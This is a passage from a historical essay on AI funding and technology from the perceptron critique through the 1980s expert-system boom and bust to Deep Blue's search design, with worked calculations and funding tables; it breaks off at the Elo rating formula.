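In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks like Rosenblatt's, which have a single layer of adjustable weights. The best-known task that these networks cannot solve with any setting of their weights is exclusive or (XOR), which requires answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on.

A second layer solves it. Unit A turns on when at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5), and unit B turns on only when both are (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5). The output unit subtracts B from A and turns on if the result exceeds 0.5.

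| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

XOR is the smallest case of parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs is on. The results on parity were more serious, because they covered perceptrons with a layer of fixed detectors in front of the adjustable weights. Each detector could compute any function of the inputs it was connected to. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron cannot compute parity unless at least one detector is connected to all the inputs.

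Suppose each detector sees at most *k* of the *n* inputs. For each number *m* from 0 to *n*, the average of the perceptron's weighted sum over all patterns with exactly *m* inputs on is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less. To give the right answers, this average must be above the threshold for every odd *m* and no higher than the threshold for every even *m*, so it must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross it at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. For a picture of 20 by 20 dots, someone would have to design a detector that looks at all 400 dots, and the learning rule could not help with that design.

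These proofs cover only networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and the two-layer solution to XOR shows that adding a layer can remove the limit. But researchers had no established way to train the extra layer.

According to Russell and Norvig, funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. They give no amounts in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, and the book may not have been the only cause, since Shannon had already expected little from this line of work for a decade or two. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh describes how the label "AI" narrowed to symbolic programs from the 1970s, while neural-network research continued under headings such as pattern recognition. Counting only grants for "AI" would therefore overstate the loss.

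### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, as the Vietnam War turned opinion against military funding in universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of that year's defence authorisation act. It limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The department moved several basic computer science research programmes to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, around the time the agency became DARPA, but the National Research Council gives the exact day and number of the 1969 law.

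ARPA's computing office was tightening its management anyway. Lawrence Roberts, who took over as director in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Until then, much of the money had come through broader projects, and few outsiders had examined it. The office now had to justify the spending to the Defense Department and Congress, where some members asked why the military was paying for chess and checkers programs.

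Researchers felt constrained, and the National Research Council thinks that to some extent they were. But it also finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much". The demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outside opinion, according to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published the result as part of the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

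The official purpose was to get an independent view of the field, but according to Haigh, the council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was using computer models to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and some respectable results. Category B, which he called a bridge between the other two, consisted mainly of building robots and writing programs that solved problems in toy worlds of coloured blocks or board games. He found progress in category B the most discouraging, and without that category he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

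Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program must try as its store of knowledge grows. Suppose a program must find, by trial and error, the four facts that together lead to a conclusion. It has about 3.9 million groups of four to try if it stores 100 facts, and about 41 billion if it stores 1,000. Ten times as much knowledge therefore requires a machine about 10,000 times as fast to finish the search in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this growth quickly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers.

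Lighthill accepted that programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion if programmers supplied enough knowledge about the particular problem. His main example was DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures using detailed knowledge of chemistry. But he considered this a setback for AI's larger ambitions, because the intelligence came from the people who supplied the knowledge. In his view, general-purpose methods had failed, and each special-purpose program had to compete with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with classical control technology, for instance, already landed aircraft more reliably than pilots did.

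Lighthill was largely right about general-purpose search, and many researchers were reaching the same view. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), later recalled that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem solvers to programs with expert knowledge. Lighthill's case against a unified field is weaker, because it depends on how he drew his categories. A method for searching or storing knowledge can be useful in both automation and psychology, whether or not anyone builds a robot with it. Lighthill himself praised the programming languages that came out of AI work.

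His most confident conclusions were also stronger than his argument supported. He called the large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach. The combinatorial explosion makes such tasks hard for a program that tries every possibility, but it does not rule out a better method.

The British government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes. The overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major national programme began in 1982.

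The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is harder to establish. The Defense Department set up a panel, which included some leading AI researchers, to review DARPA's AI work, and it raised several of the same questions as Lighthill. George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director, drew on the panel's findings. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, where the robot Shakey had been built. The National Research Council connects these events with Lighthill, but it also cites the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who said the report "didn't affect this country".

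### DARPA's speech programme

While Lighthill was writing, DARPA started a large project in one of the areas he dismissed. In 1971 Roberts launched the Speech Understanding Research programme at $3 million a year for five years, or about $22 million a year in 2025 dollars, converted from 1973 prices. A National Academy committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also led ALPAC, had advised against it. According to Roberts, Pierce said a computer could never understand human speech.

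Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, proposed a more modest target of 1,000 words, spoken by a few people in a quiet room on a restricted subject. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

When the five years were up, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, though the participants never agreed on whether it had. DARPA and the contractors had not decided at the start how to test the systems. Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a system too, but nobody tested the one that SRI and System Development Corporation had built together. Some in the AI community, including some DARPA managers, concluded that the programme had failed.

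DARPA ended the programme and did not fund the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a demonstration conspicuous enough to save it. Others blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on a young field. Because the programme arguably reached its technical target, DARPA's decision is poor evidence that the technology had stalled.

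One Carnegie Mellon project also moved away from symbolic AI. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, wrote a program called DRAGON, a predecessor of HARPY. While other teams tried to give their systems grammar and knowledge of what a speaker was likely to mean, the Bakers relied on statistics, such as the probability that one word would follow another. Their program soon began to outperform competing programs.

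### Was there a winter between 1974 and 1980?

Several AI groups lost most of their funding, but the cuts do not fit neatly into the years from 1974 to 1980, which popular histories increasingly call the first AI winter. The American cuts in machine translation followed a 1966 report, and neural-network research began to decline soon after 1969. The clearest losses between 1974 and 1980 were in the British laboratories, American robotics and the speech programme.

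Haigh's main evidence against a winter is the growth in membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, a growth rate of about 23 per cent a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

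Other evidence also suggests that interest in AI grew during the 1970s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books throughout the decade. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Publishers released seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977, and universities made the subject a regular part of computer science degrees.

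This is good evidence of interest in AI but weak evidence of funding, because a student or an engineer could join SIGART without holding a grant. The group's bulletin also counted as members of the field a "diffuse set" of people in other areas who thought AI might be relevant to them. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered while the rest of the field grew. Researchers at those laboratories gave most of the keynote speeches and wrote most of the memoirs, so people could easily have come to remember their bad years as the history of the whole field.

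Nilsson remembered funding in this period quite differently from the popular histories. He called the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. In his account, the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research difficult, but the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. He had worked at SRI, which lost robotics money, so his favorable view does not simply reflect success in getting funding. But his decade includes the commercial boom of the early 1980s, which could make the whole period look better.

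The National Research Council's finding about Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford is also evidence against a general collapse in funding. But the council gives no yearly amounts, and the finding appears in an account of Roberts's management, which began in 1969, so it may not cover the late 1970s. Inflation could also have reduced what laboratories could buy with budgets that stayed level in dollars.

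Britain came closest to a real AI winter, as funding and interest both fell sharply. In the United States, interest rose throughout the 1970s. The known cuts there affected particular subjects, while the three largest university laboratories kept most of their support. Without a yearly series of federal AI spending for the decade, nobody can rule out a moderate fall in the total, but the evidence does not support a general American winter.

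### How far off human-level AI seemed

Even before Lighthill's report appeared, confidence in early success was lower than the famous forecasts of the 1960s suggest. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, more respondents thought human-level machines were over 50 years away than expected them within 20, and the other 32 per cent chose something in between. The questionnaire apparently did not ask how sure people were. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey of experts until 2005, so there is no way to measure how much the setbacks of the 1970s changed opinion.

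Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, thought slow computers explained much of the disappointment. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he found that existing computers had about one millionth the processing capacity of intelligent nervous systems. He argued that this shortage was distorting research, and that electronics could close the gap within a decade. A million-fold gain takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling every two years, so Moravec's schedule required either much faster progress or much larger machines.

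Moravec's argument is compatible with Lighthill's claim that the combinatorial explosion cancels out any gain in speed, because the two apply to different kinds of work. In a plain chess search, a machine a million times faster looks only about four moves further ahead. Recognising an object in a picture can take a roughly fixed amount of calculation, in which case the same gain cuts 12 days of computing to one second. Lighthill himself had complained about how much computer time robots needed to tell everyday objects apart.

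Speech recognition gave Moravec's side some support. After finishing at Carnegie Mellon in 1975, the Bakers went to IBM and developed a program that could recognise continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The method worked, but an IBM System/370 took about an hour to decode one sentence. For a sentence that takes four seconds to say, that was about 900 times too slow to keep up with the speaker.

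Faster computers could not help when researchers did not know what to program, and McCarthy thought this lack of knowledge was the larger problem. In 1977 he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

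## 1980 to 1993: expert systems, from boom to collapse

By the late 1970s many AI researchers had stopped looking for a general method of reasoning and were collecting specialist knowledge instead. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that a program's success depends mainly on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge in it. This idea led to expert systems, which apply hand-written rules within one narrow field (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Companies and governments spent heavily on them for a few years.

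### Rules and the inference engine

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts about the subject and if-then rules from specialists. The inference engine is the program that applies those rules to the case at hand. Here are three simplified rules, made up in the style of MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford:

- Stain rule: if the bacterium is rod-shaped and gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain), and the patient's immune defences are weak, then it is *Pseudomonas*.
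- Burn rule: if the patient has serious burns, then it is *Pseudomonas*.
- Blood-count rule: if the patient's white-cell count is very low, then the immune defences are weak.

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To test for *Pseudomonas*, the engine finds the rules that lead to that conclusion and checks their conditions. The laboratory supplies the bacterium's shape and stain. The state of the immune defences has not been entered, so the engine makes finding it a new goal, finds the blood-count rule, and prompts the doctor for the white-cell count. The Logic Theorist had worked backwards from its theorems in much the same way. The method suits diagnosis because the doctor has to answer only the questions that bear on a suspected illness.

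Forward chaining starts from the known facts. Once the doctor enters a low white-cell count, the blood-count rule adds "weak immune defences" to the facts, which may meet the remaining conditions of the stain rule. The engine continues applying rules until none adds a new fact. Forward chaining suits tasks such as planning a computer's layout from a customer's order, where all the facts are known at the start and the possible layouts are far too many to test one by one.

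With either method, the engine can print the rules it used. Designers soon found that users distrusted answers without reasons, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of the period's AI companies.

The same record helped the people who wrote the rules, who were called knowledge engineers. As Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the specialist what was wrong. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. But many specialists could not put what they knew into a form that an engineer could use, roughly as Dreyfus had predicted in 1965.

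### Combining uncertain evidence

Medical evidence seldom proves a diagnosis, so MYCIN's designers gave each rule a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. If two rules with positive certainties *a* and *b* support the same diagnosis, then

combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

If the stain rule has a certainty of 0.6 and the burn rule 0.4, the combined certainty for a patient who meets the conditions of both is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The stain rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the burn rule closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

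If a condition is uncertain, the rule contributes less to the combined certainty. If the laboratory is only 0.5 certain of the stain, the stain rule contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the combined certainty falls to 0.3 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.58.

The formula is convenient because a specialist has to supply only one number per rule, but it treats every rule as separate evidence. Serious burns weaken the immune system, so a burned patient may meet the conditions of both rules for partly the same reason, and 0.76 is then too high. To fix this, an engineer has to notice the overlap and then lower a number or write a special rule for burned patients.

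### DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON

DENDRAL, usually considered the first expert system, began at Stanford in 1965. Feigenbaum built it with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the philosopher Bruce Buchanan. They designed it to work out the structure of an organic molecule from its chemical formula and mass spectrum, which records the fragments the molecule breaks into. Lederberg had an algorithm that could list every possible structure for a given formula, but the list could be very long. The team therefore interviewed chemists and turned their methods into rules for discarding structures that did not fit the spectrum. The National Research Council reports that DENDRAL took almost ten years to develop and rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compounds.

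MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed between 1972 and 1980, helped doctors identify blood infections and choose antibiotics. In a blind trial, eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of the time. Each prescriber received only 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best of the five by two ratings. The trial supports the claim that MYCIN could match specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, but it was too small to show that MYCIN was better.

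MYCIN's designers kept the medical rules separate from the inference engine. Removing the rules left EMYCIN, or "empty MYCIN", which engineers could fill with rules from another field. Companies later sold many such "shells". With a shell, engineers didn't have to program an engine, but someone still had to interview experts and write the rules. According to Roland and Shiman, MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year.

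The best-known commercial system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed plans for assembling the machines. The first version, delivered in 1980, had 480 rules. DEC itself estimated that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, partly by replacing a long process of review and testing. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems mentioned XCON's success.

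By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software of its internal expert systems. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the upkeep came to about $6 million, still a bargain if the savings were real. A company a tenth of DEC's size might have saved $4 million with a similar system, which would not have covered the cost of a staff that size.

### Cyc and the $500 million figure

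Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought expert systems needed common sense as well as specialist rules. In his project, Cyc, he planned to write down everyday knowledge until the program could learn the rest by reading. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, made up of American companies, took on the project.

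Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone. Phillips dates the project at MCC from 1984 to the end of 1994, so $500 million would mean roughly $50 million a year. DARPA spent at most $44 million a year on basic AI research between 1984 and 1988. Four hundred researchers would also have put in Lenat's 2,000 person-years in five years, and Cyc was far from finished by then.

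The two figures are consistent, since over ten years they come to $125,000 per researcher per year, a reasonable cost for an industrial laboratory. But they probably cover the whole consortium, which had other research programmes too, so they are not much help in estimating Cyc's own budget.

Lenat and his colleagues originally planned to finish Cyc in ten years. In 1989 they expected to need five more years, and in 1999 the estimate for a consumer product was about another ten. Lenat moved the project into his own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules. Haigh suggests that a single consistent store of everyday knowledge may be impossible. Much of common sense depends on the setting. For example, "People cannot fly" is true in a street but false in an airport, and an engineer has to enter that distinction too.

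### Japan's challenge and the government programmes

In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which involved its government, universities and companies. Its aims included computers that people could address in ordinary language, and its planners hoped to achieve AI by 1992. In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum, who was not a neutral observer because he had co-founded three AI companies, called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Phillips concludes that the fears of Japanese superiority were unfounded, but the campaign succeeded.

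Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which was running by 1983 and was funded by government and industry. It covered expert systems, chip design, software engineering and speech technology, so only part of its budget counts as AI funding. It also revived British AI after the cuts that followed the Lighthill report, although it produced fewer start-ups than American research did. The European Community set up its own research programme, ESPRIT.

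In the United States, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years (about $3.2 billion in 2025 dollars, converted from 1983 prices). The money was for chips and new types of computer as well as AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and let the uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would want something more concrete. According to the Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding, Cooper built his proposal around a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. He got his budget, but DARPA now had public targets with deadlines.

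The National Research Council gives yearly figures for all federal AI research, in millions of current dollars:

| Year | Outside Strategic Computing | Strategic Computing | Total | Applied research, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.6 | 49.0 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 94.1 | 63.0 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 136.0 | 116.0 | 252.0 | 68% |
| 1987 | 165.0 | 92.0 | 257.0 | 67% |
| 1988 | 159.0 | 115.0 | 274.0 | 69% |

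The total rose 2.6-fold in four years. Adjusted for inflation, it rose 2.3-fold, from about $327 million to $746 million in 2025 dollars. Funding outside Strategic Computing nearly tripled before adjusting for inflation, so the military programme accounts for only part of the growth.

These totals depend on what officials counted as AI, and the council calls the budget categories somewhat arbitrary. Roland and Shiman report a much smaller sum for the AI research that DARPA's computing office managed. That funding was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million a year with the new programme. About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

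### Start-ups and Lisp machines

Private investors followed. Peter Hart, a veteran of the period, remembered new expert-system companies forming at what seemed like one a week. By 1986 the four best-known (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Carnegie Group and Inference) had raised $72 million between them, according to Phillips. Palladian, which sold financial planning systems, raised more than $20 million.

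Other companies built computers for the new software. Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, a language that John McCarthy invented in 1958 for handling lists of symbols. Lisp tags each piece of data with its type, and ordinary processors needed extra instructions to check the tags. Lisp programs also needed a lot of memory. In 1974 researchers at MIT's AI laboratory, which DARPA largely funded, built a prototype computer with a processor designed for Lisp. It later had windows, a mouse and good programming tools, all rare at the time.

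Two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics, grew out of this work in 1980. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, or about $390,000 in 2025 dollars. By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58 per cent of it. LMI had raised about $40 million from investors by then, and Symbolics eventually raised more than $70 million.

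Together, these seven companies raised about $200 million over several years, less than the federal government spent on AI research in 1986 alone. The comparison leaves out what large companies spent on their own AI groups, which nobody seems to have added up. Much of the start-ups' revenue also came from the government. Phillips thinks they became too dependent on it, partly because their academic founders knew how to win DARPA contracts but had little experience selling to companies.

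Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million.

### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed what might happen if the boom ended badly. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) described a worst case for five years later. Strategic Computing would collapse because its self-driving vehicles had failed, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and big companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would rename their projects.

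McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought the full scenario unlikely but described "deep unease" among researchers that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, and a few months of AI experience were enough to get a well-paid job.

### Workstations overtake Lisp machines

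The hardware companies failed first, in large part because hardware was improving so quickly. If a Lisp machine ran Lisp four times as fast as a general-purpose workstation, and workstation speeds doubled every two years, the lead would disappear in four years unless the specialist maker kept up. Makers of general-purpose machines could spread the cost of each new design over many more customers.

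The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, about 19 per cent a year, but this was too slow to keep up with the competition. Phillips elsewhere puts the price at $25,000 to $30,000 when workstations from Sun Microsystems began to compete. The Symbolics machine was still much better for writing Lisp programs, but it cost about twice as much as a Sun, and Lisp software was available for the Sun. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC Alpha could imitate a Symbolics machine in software at about the highest speed Symbolics' own chips had reached. Imitating each Symbolics instruction takes several Alpha instructions, so the Alpha itself was considerably faster.

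LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics cut its staff and tried selling Lisp processors that plugged into other companies' computers, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Its managers had made its finances worse in 1986 by signing ten-year leases on offices for growth that did not happen. Texas Instruments had also undercut both companies with its own Lisp machine, which it could afford to sell at a loss.

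### Brittle rules and costly upkeep

The software companies also had problems, even though cheaper computers meant that customers no longer needed a special machine. Many had written their products in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and Lisp programs could not easily reach the databases where customers usually kept their data. Phillips found that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use.

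The value of such a product could fall quickly. In 1987 Palladian was charging $136,000 for a system that helped managers plan factory operations. Later that year it sold the product itself to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Carnegie Group adapted it for personal computers and charged $4,000 a copy.

McCarthy criticised expert systems as brittle, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar case can fall back on general knowledge of the body, or at least recognise that something is odd. A system like MYCIN has only its rules, so if none of them covers the case, it may find no answer or apply a rule meant for other patients.

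Expert systems also became harder to maintain as they grew. A set of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs that might overlap or conflict, and a set of 30,000 contains about 450 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but maintainers have to know which ones aren't. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them, at wages the boom had driven up.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea in research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Companies such as Oracle turned relational databases into standard business software. They could sell the same product to a bank and an airline, and each customer already had the data to put in it, whereas the buyer of an expert-system shell still had to produce the rules.

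DARPA tried to get around this problem with a general-purpose shell for all its military projects. In 1984 it gave the main contracts to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Feigenbaum had helped found. Teknowledge finished late and without all the features it had promised. IntelliCorp built several of the planned parts but never made them work together properly.

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought the goal itself was mistaken. He believed expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks, and that no general principle linked them. He told both companies to expect no further support after their current contracts ended.

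### Missed military milestones

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving land vehicle, the programme's flagship project. Some of the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon was useful in later vehicles but did not help in budget discussions at the time.

The pilot's associate lasted longer. Its design combined five expert systems, which covered mission planning, the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed tested its version in a simulator. The system found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of calculation.

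The Good Science Project does not count this as a failure, because the planners had expected faster computers to arrive in time. That expectation was reasonable, since a sixfold gain takes about 2.6 doublings, or a little over five years at one doubling every two years. Ordinary progress would have solved the problem by about 1993. The Air Force was pleased with the test and hoped to have a version ready to fly within three years. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force moved the project into further development, but it ended around 1991 without producing a finished system.

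### Why faster computers did little for expert systems

The pilot's associate needed more speed because its rules were already written but ran too slowly. For most expert systems, writing the rules was harder than running them fast enough.

DARPA's Strategic Computing program promised expert systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The increase in speed would cut the time needed to go through all 30,000 rules once from five minutes, at 100 rules a second, to two and a half seconds. But at MYCIN's rate of 24 rules per person per year, writing the rules would take about 1,260 person-years on either machine. That rate is probably too pessimistic, since MYCIN's team was still inventing the method. If later engineers worked ten times as fast, they would still need about 126 person-years.

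A faster computer lets a chess program look further ahead, even if only by a few moves. But if an expert system already answers within a second or so, a faster computer just produces the same answer sooner. The system's answers improve only when someone adds or corrects a rule.

DARPA also paid for computers with thousands of processors working at once. The most famous was Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed with AI in mind. It was very hard to program, and Roland and Shiman write that many of the machines seem to have stood idle for lack of suitable software. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. By then DARPA had largely given up on machine intelligence as the goal of the programme and turned to scientific computing problems such as weather forecasting, where scientists already had the equations and extra speed was immediately useful.

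Speech recognition was the main success on the AI side of Strategic Computing. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could keep up with a speaker and get more than 90 per cent of the words right. Its vocabulary was as large as that of the Bakers' slow program at IBM. The improvement came partly from better methods, but faster machines also helped, because a recogniser that relied on statistics could use the extra speed to process more of them without another round of interviews with experts.

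### The winter after 1987

Haigh calls the two-decade slump after the boom the real AI winter, and says that McDermott's scenario came true "just as described". His evidence is strongest for a decline in interest in the field. In English-language books, "expert systems" appeared as often as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and use of both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Between 1995 and 2010, no one won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI.

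Funding did not follow McDermott's timetable so closely. Federal AI funding was still rising in 1988, although the part outside Strategic Computing had fallen from $165 million to $159 million. All four leading expert-system companies survived into the late 1990s, independently or inside larger firms. The clearest known cut came later, when DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of about 45 per cent after inflation.

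The slump was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Some of the apparent decline was a change of name, as McDermott had predicted. Companies began to call their products by the more modest name "knowledge-based systems". The 1986 work on backpropagation had given neural-network researchers an effective way to train several layers, and they mostly went on working under other labels, such as machine learning. Expert systems remained in use as ordinary business software. A review published in 1997 estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year.

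## 1986 to 2011: chess machines, statistical learning and neural networks before fast hardware

Faster computers did little for expert systems, because people still had to write the rules. More speed could improve chess programs, speech recognisers and neural networks, which researchers kept developing through the slump in AI.

### How Deep Blue worked

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It chose its moves by minimax with alpha-beta pruning, and most of the computation ran on chips built only for chess. Hsu (1999), who designed these chips, explains their design in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*.

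The machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips. To look 12 moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move, it searched in three stages. One processor searched the first four moves, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four, which produced about a million. The chess chips searched the last four moves and continued through captures and some checks until the position was quiet. The processors handled less than 1 per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth, and they could follow forcing lines to about 40 moves.

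Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion per move. With 35 legal moves per position, ideal alpha-beta search needs a minimum of about 3.7 billion positions to look 12 moves ahead. Deep Blue examined about 11 times that minimum, including the extra positions it searched in captures and forcing lines. Plain minimax search to the same depth would have taken more than 500 years per move at Deep Blue's speed.

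In an early measurement that Hsu cites, following sequences of captures to the end improved a chess program's play as much as looking four moves further ahead. This made the search only two to four times as large, whereas looking four moves further can make it a thousand times as large.

The chips also contained the scoring formula. A fast part added up the values of the pieces on their squares in one clock cycle. A slower part took 11 cycles and scored features such as pawn structure, pinned pieces and king safety. For a king that had not yet castled, it calculated three safety scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying put, and combined them according to how easy castling would be. The chip skipped the slow part when the fast score was already decisive, and at realistic depths used it for only about 15 per cent of positions.

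People chose the features in this formula and set their weights, and the team changed some of the weights between games in the 1997 match. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do one chess chip's work on one position. On that basis, Hsu equates Deep Blue's normal speed with about 8 trillion instructions a second. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports that the machine's general-purpose processors reached only 11.38 billion FLOP/s on a standard test, which ranked it 259th among the world's supercomputers. Instructions and FLOPs are different units, but with a gap of about 700-fold, most of the machine's power was almost certainly useless for anything but chess.

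### What the 1997 match showed

IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, credits the machine's rematch win over Kasparov to "brute force computing power". Hsu gives more weight to chess knowledge. An earlier Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two easily. For the rematch, the team put as much adjustable chess knowledge on the chip as it could and treated speed as secondary. The new machine was also twice as fast, so the two matches do not show how much speed and knowledge each contributed.

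Hsu's tests against commercial chess programs come closer to doing so. Early in 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single chess chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer (PC). The chip still won all ten games. Since both sides searched at about the same speed, the chip's better scoring formula probably made the difference. But a PC could not have run that formula at the same speed. At 40,000 instructions per position, a 180 MHz processor carrying out one instruction per cycle would have scored 4,500 positions a second, compared with at least 140,000 for the slowed chip. Special hardware therefore made the additional chess knowledge practical to use, as well as speeding up the search.

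Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

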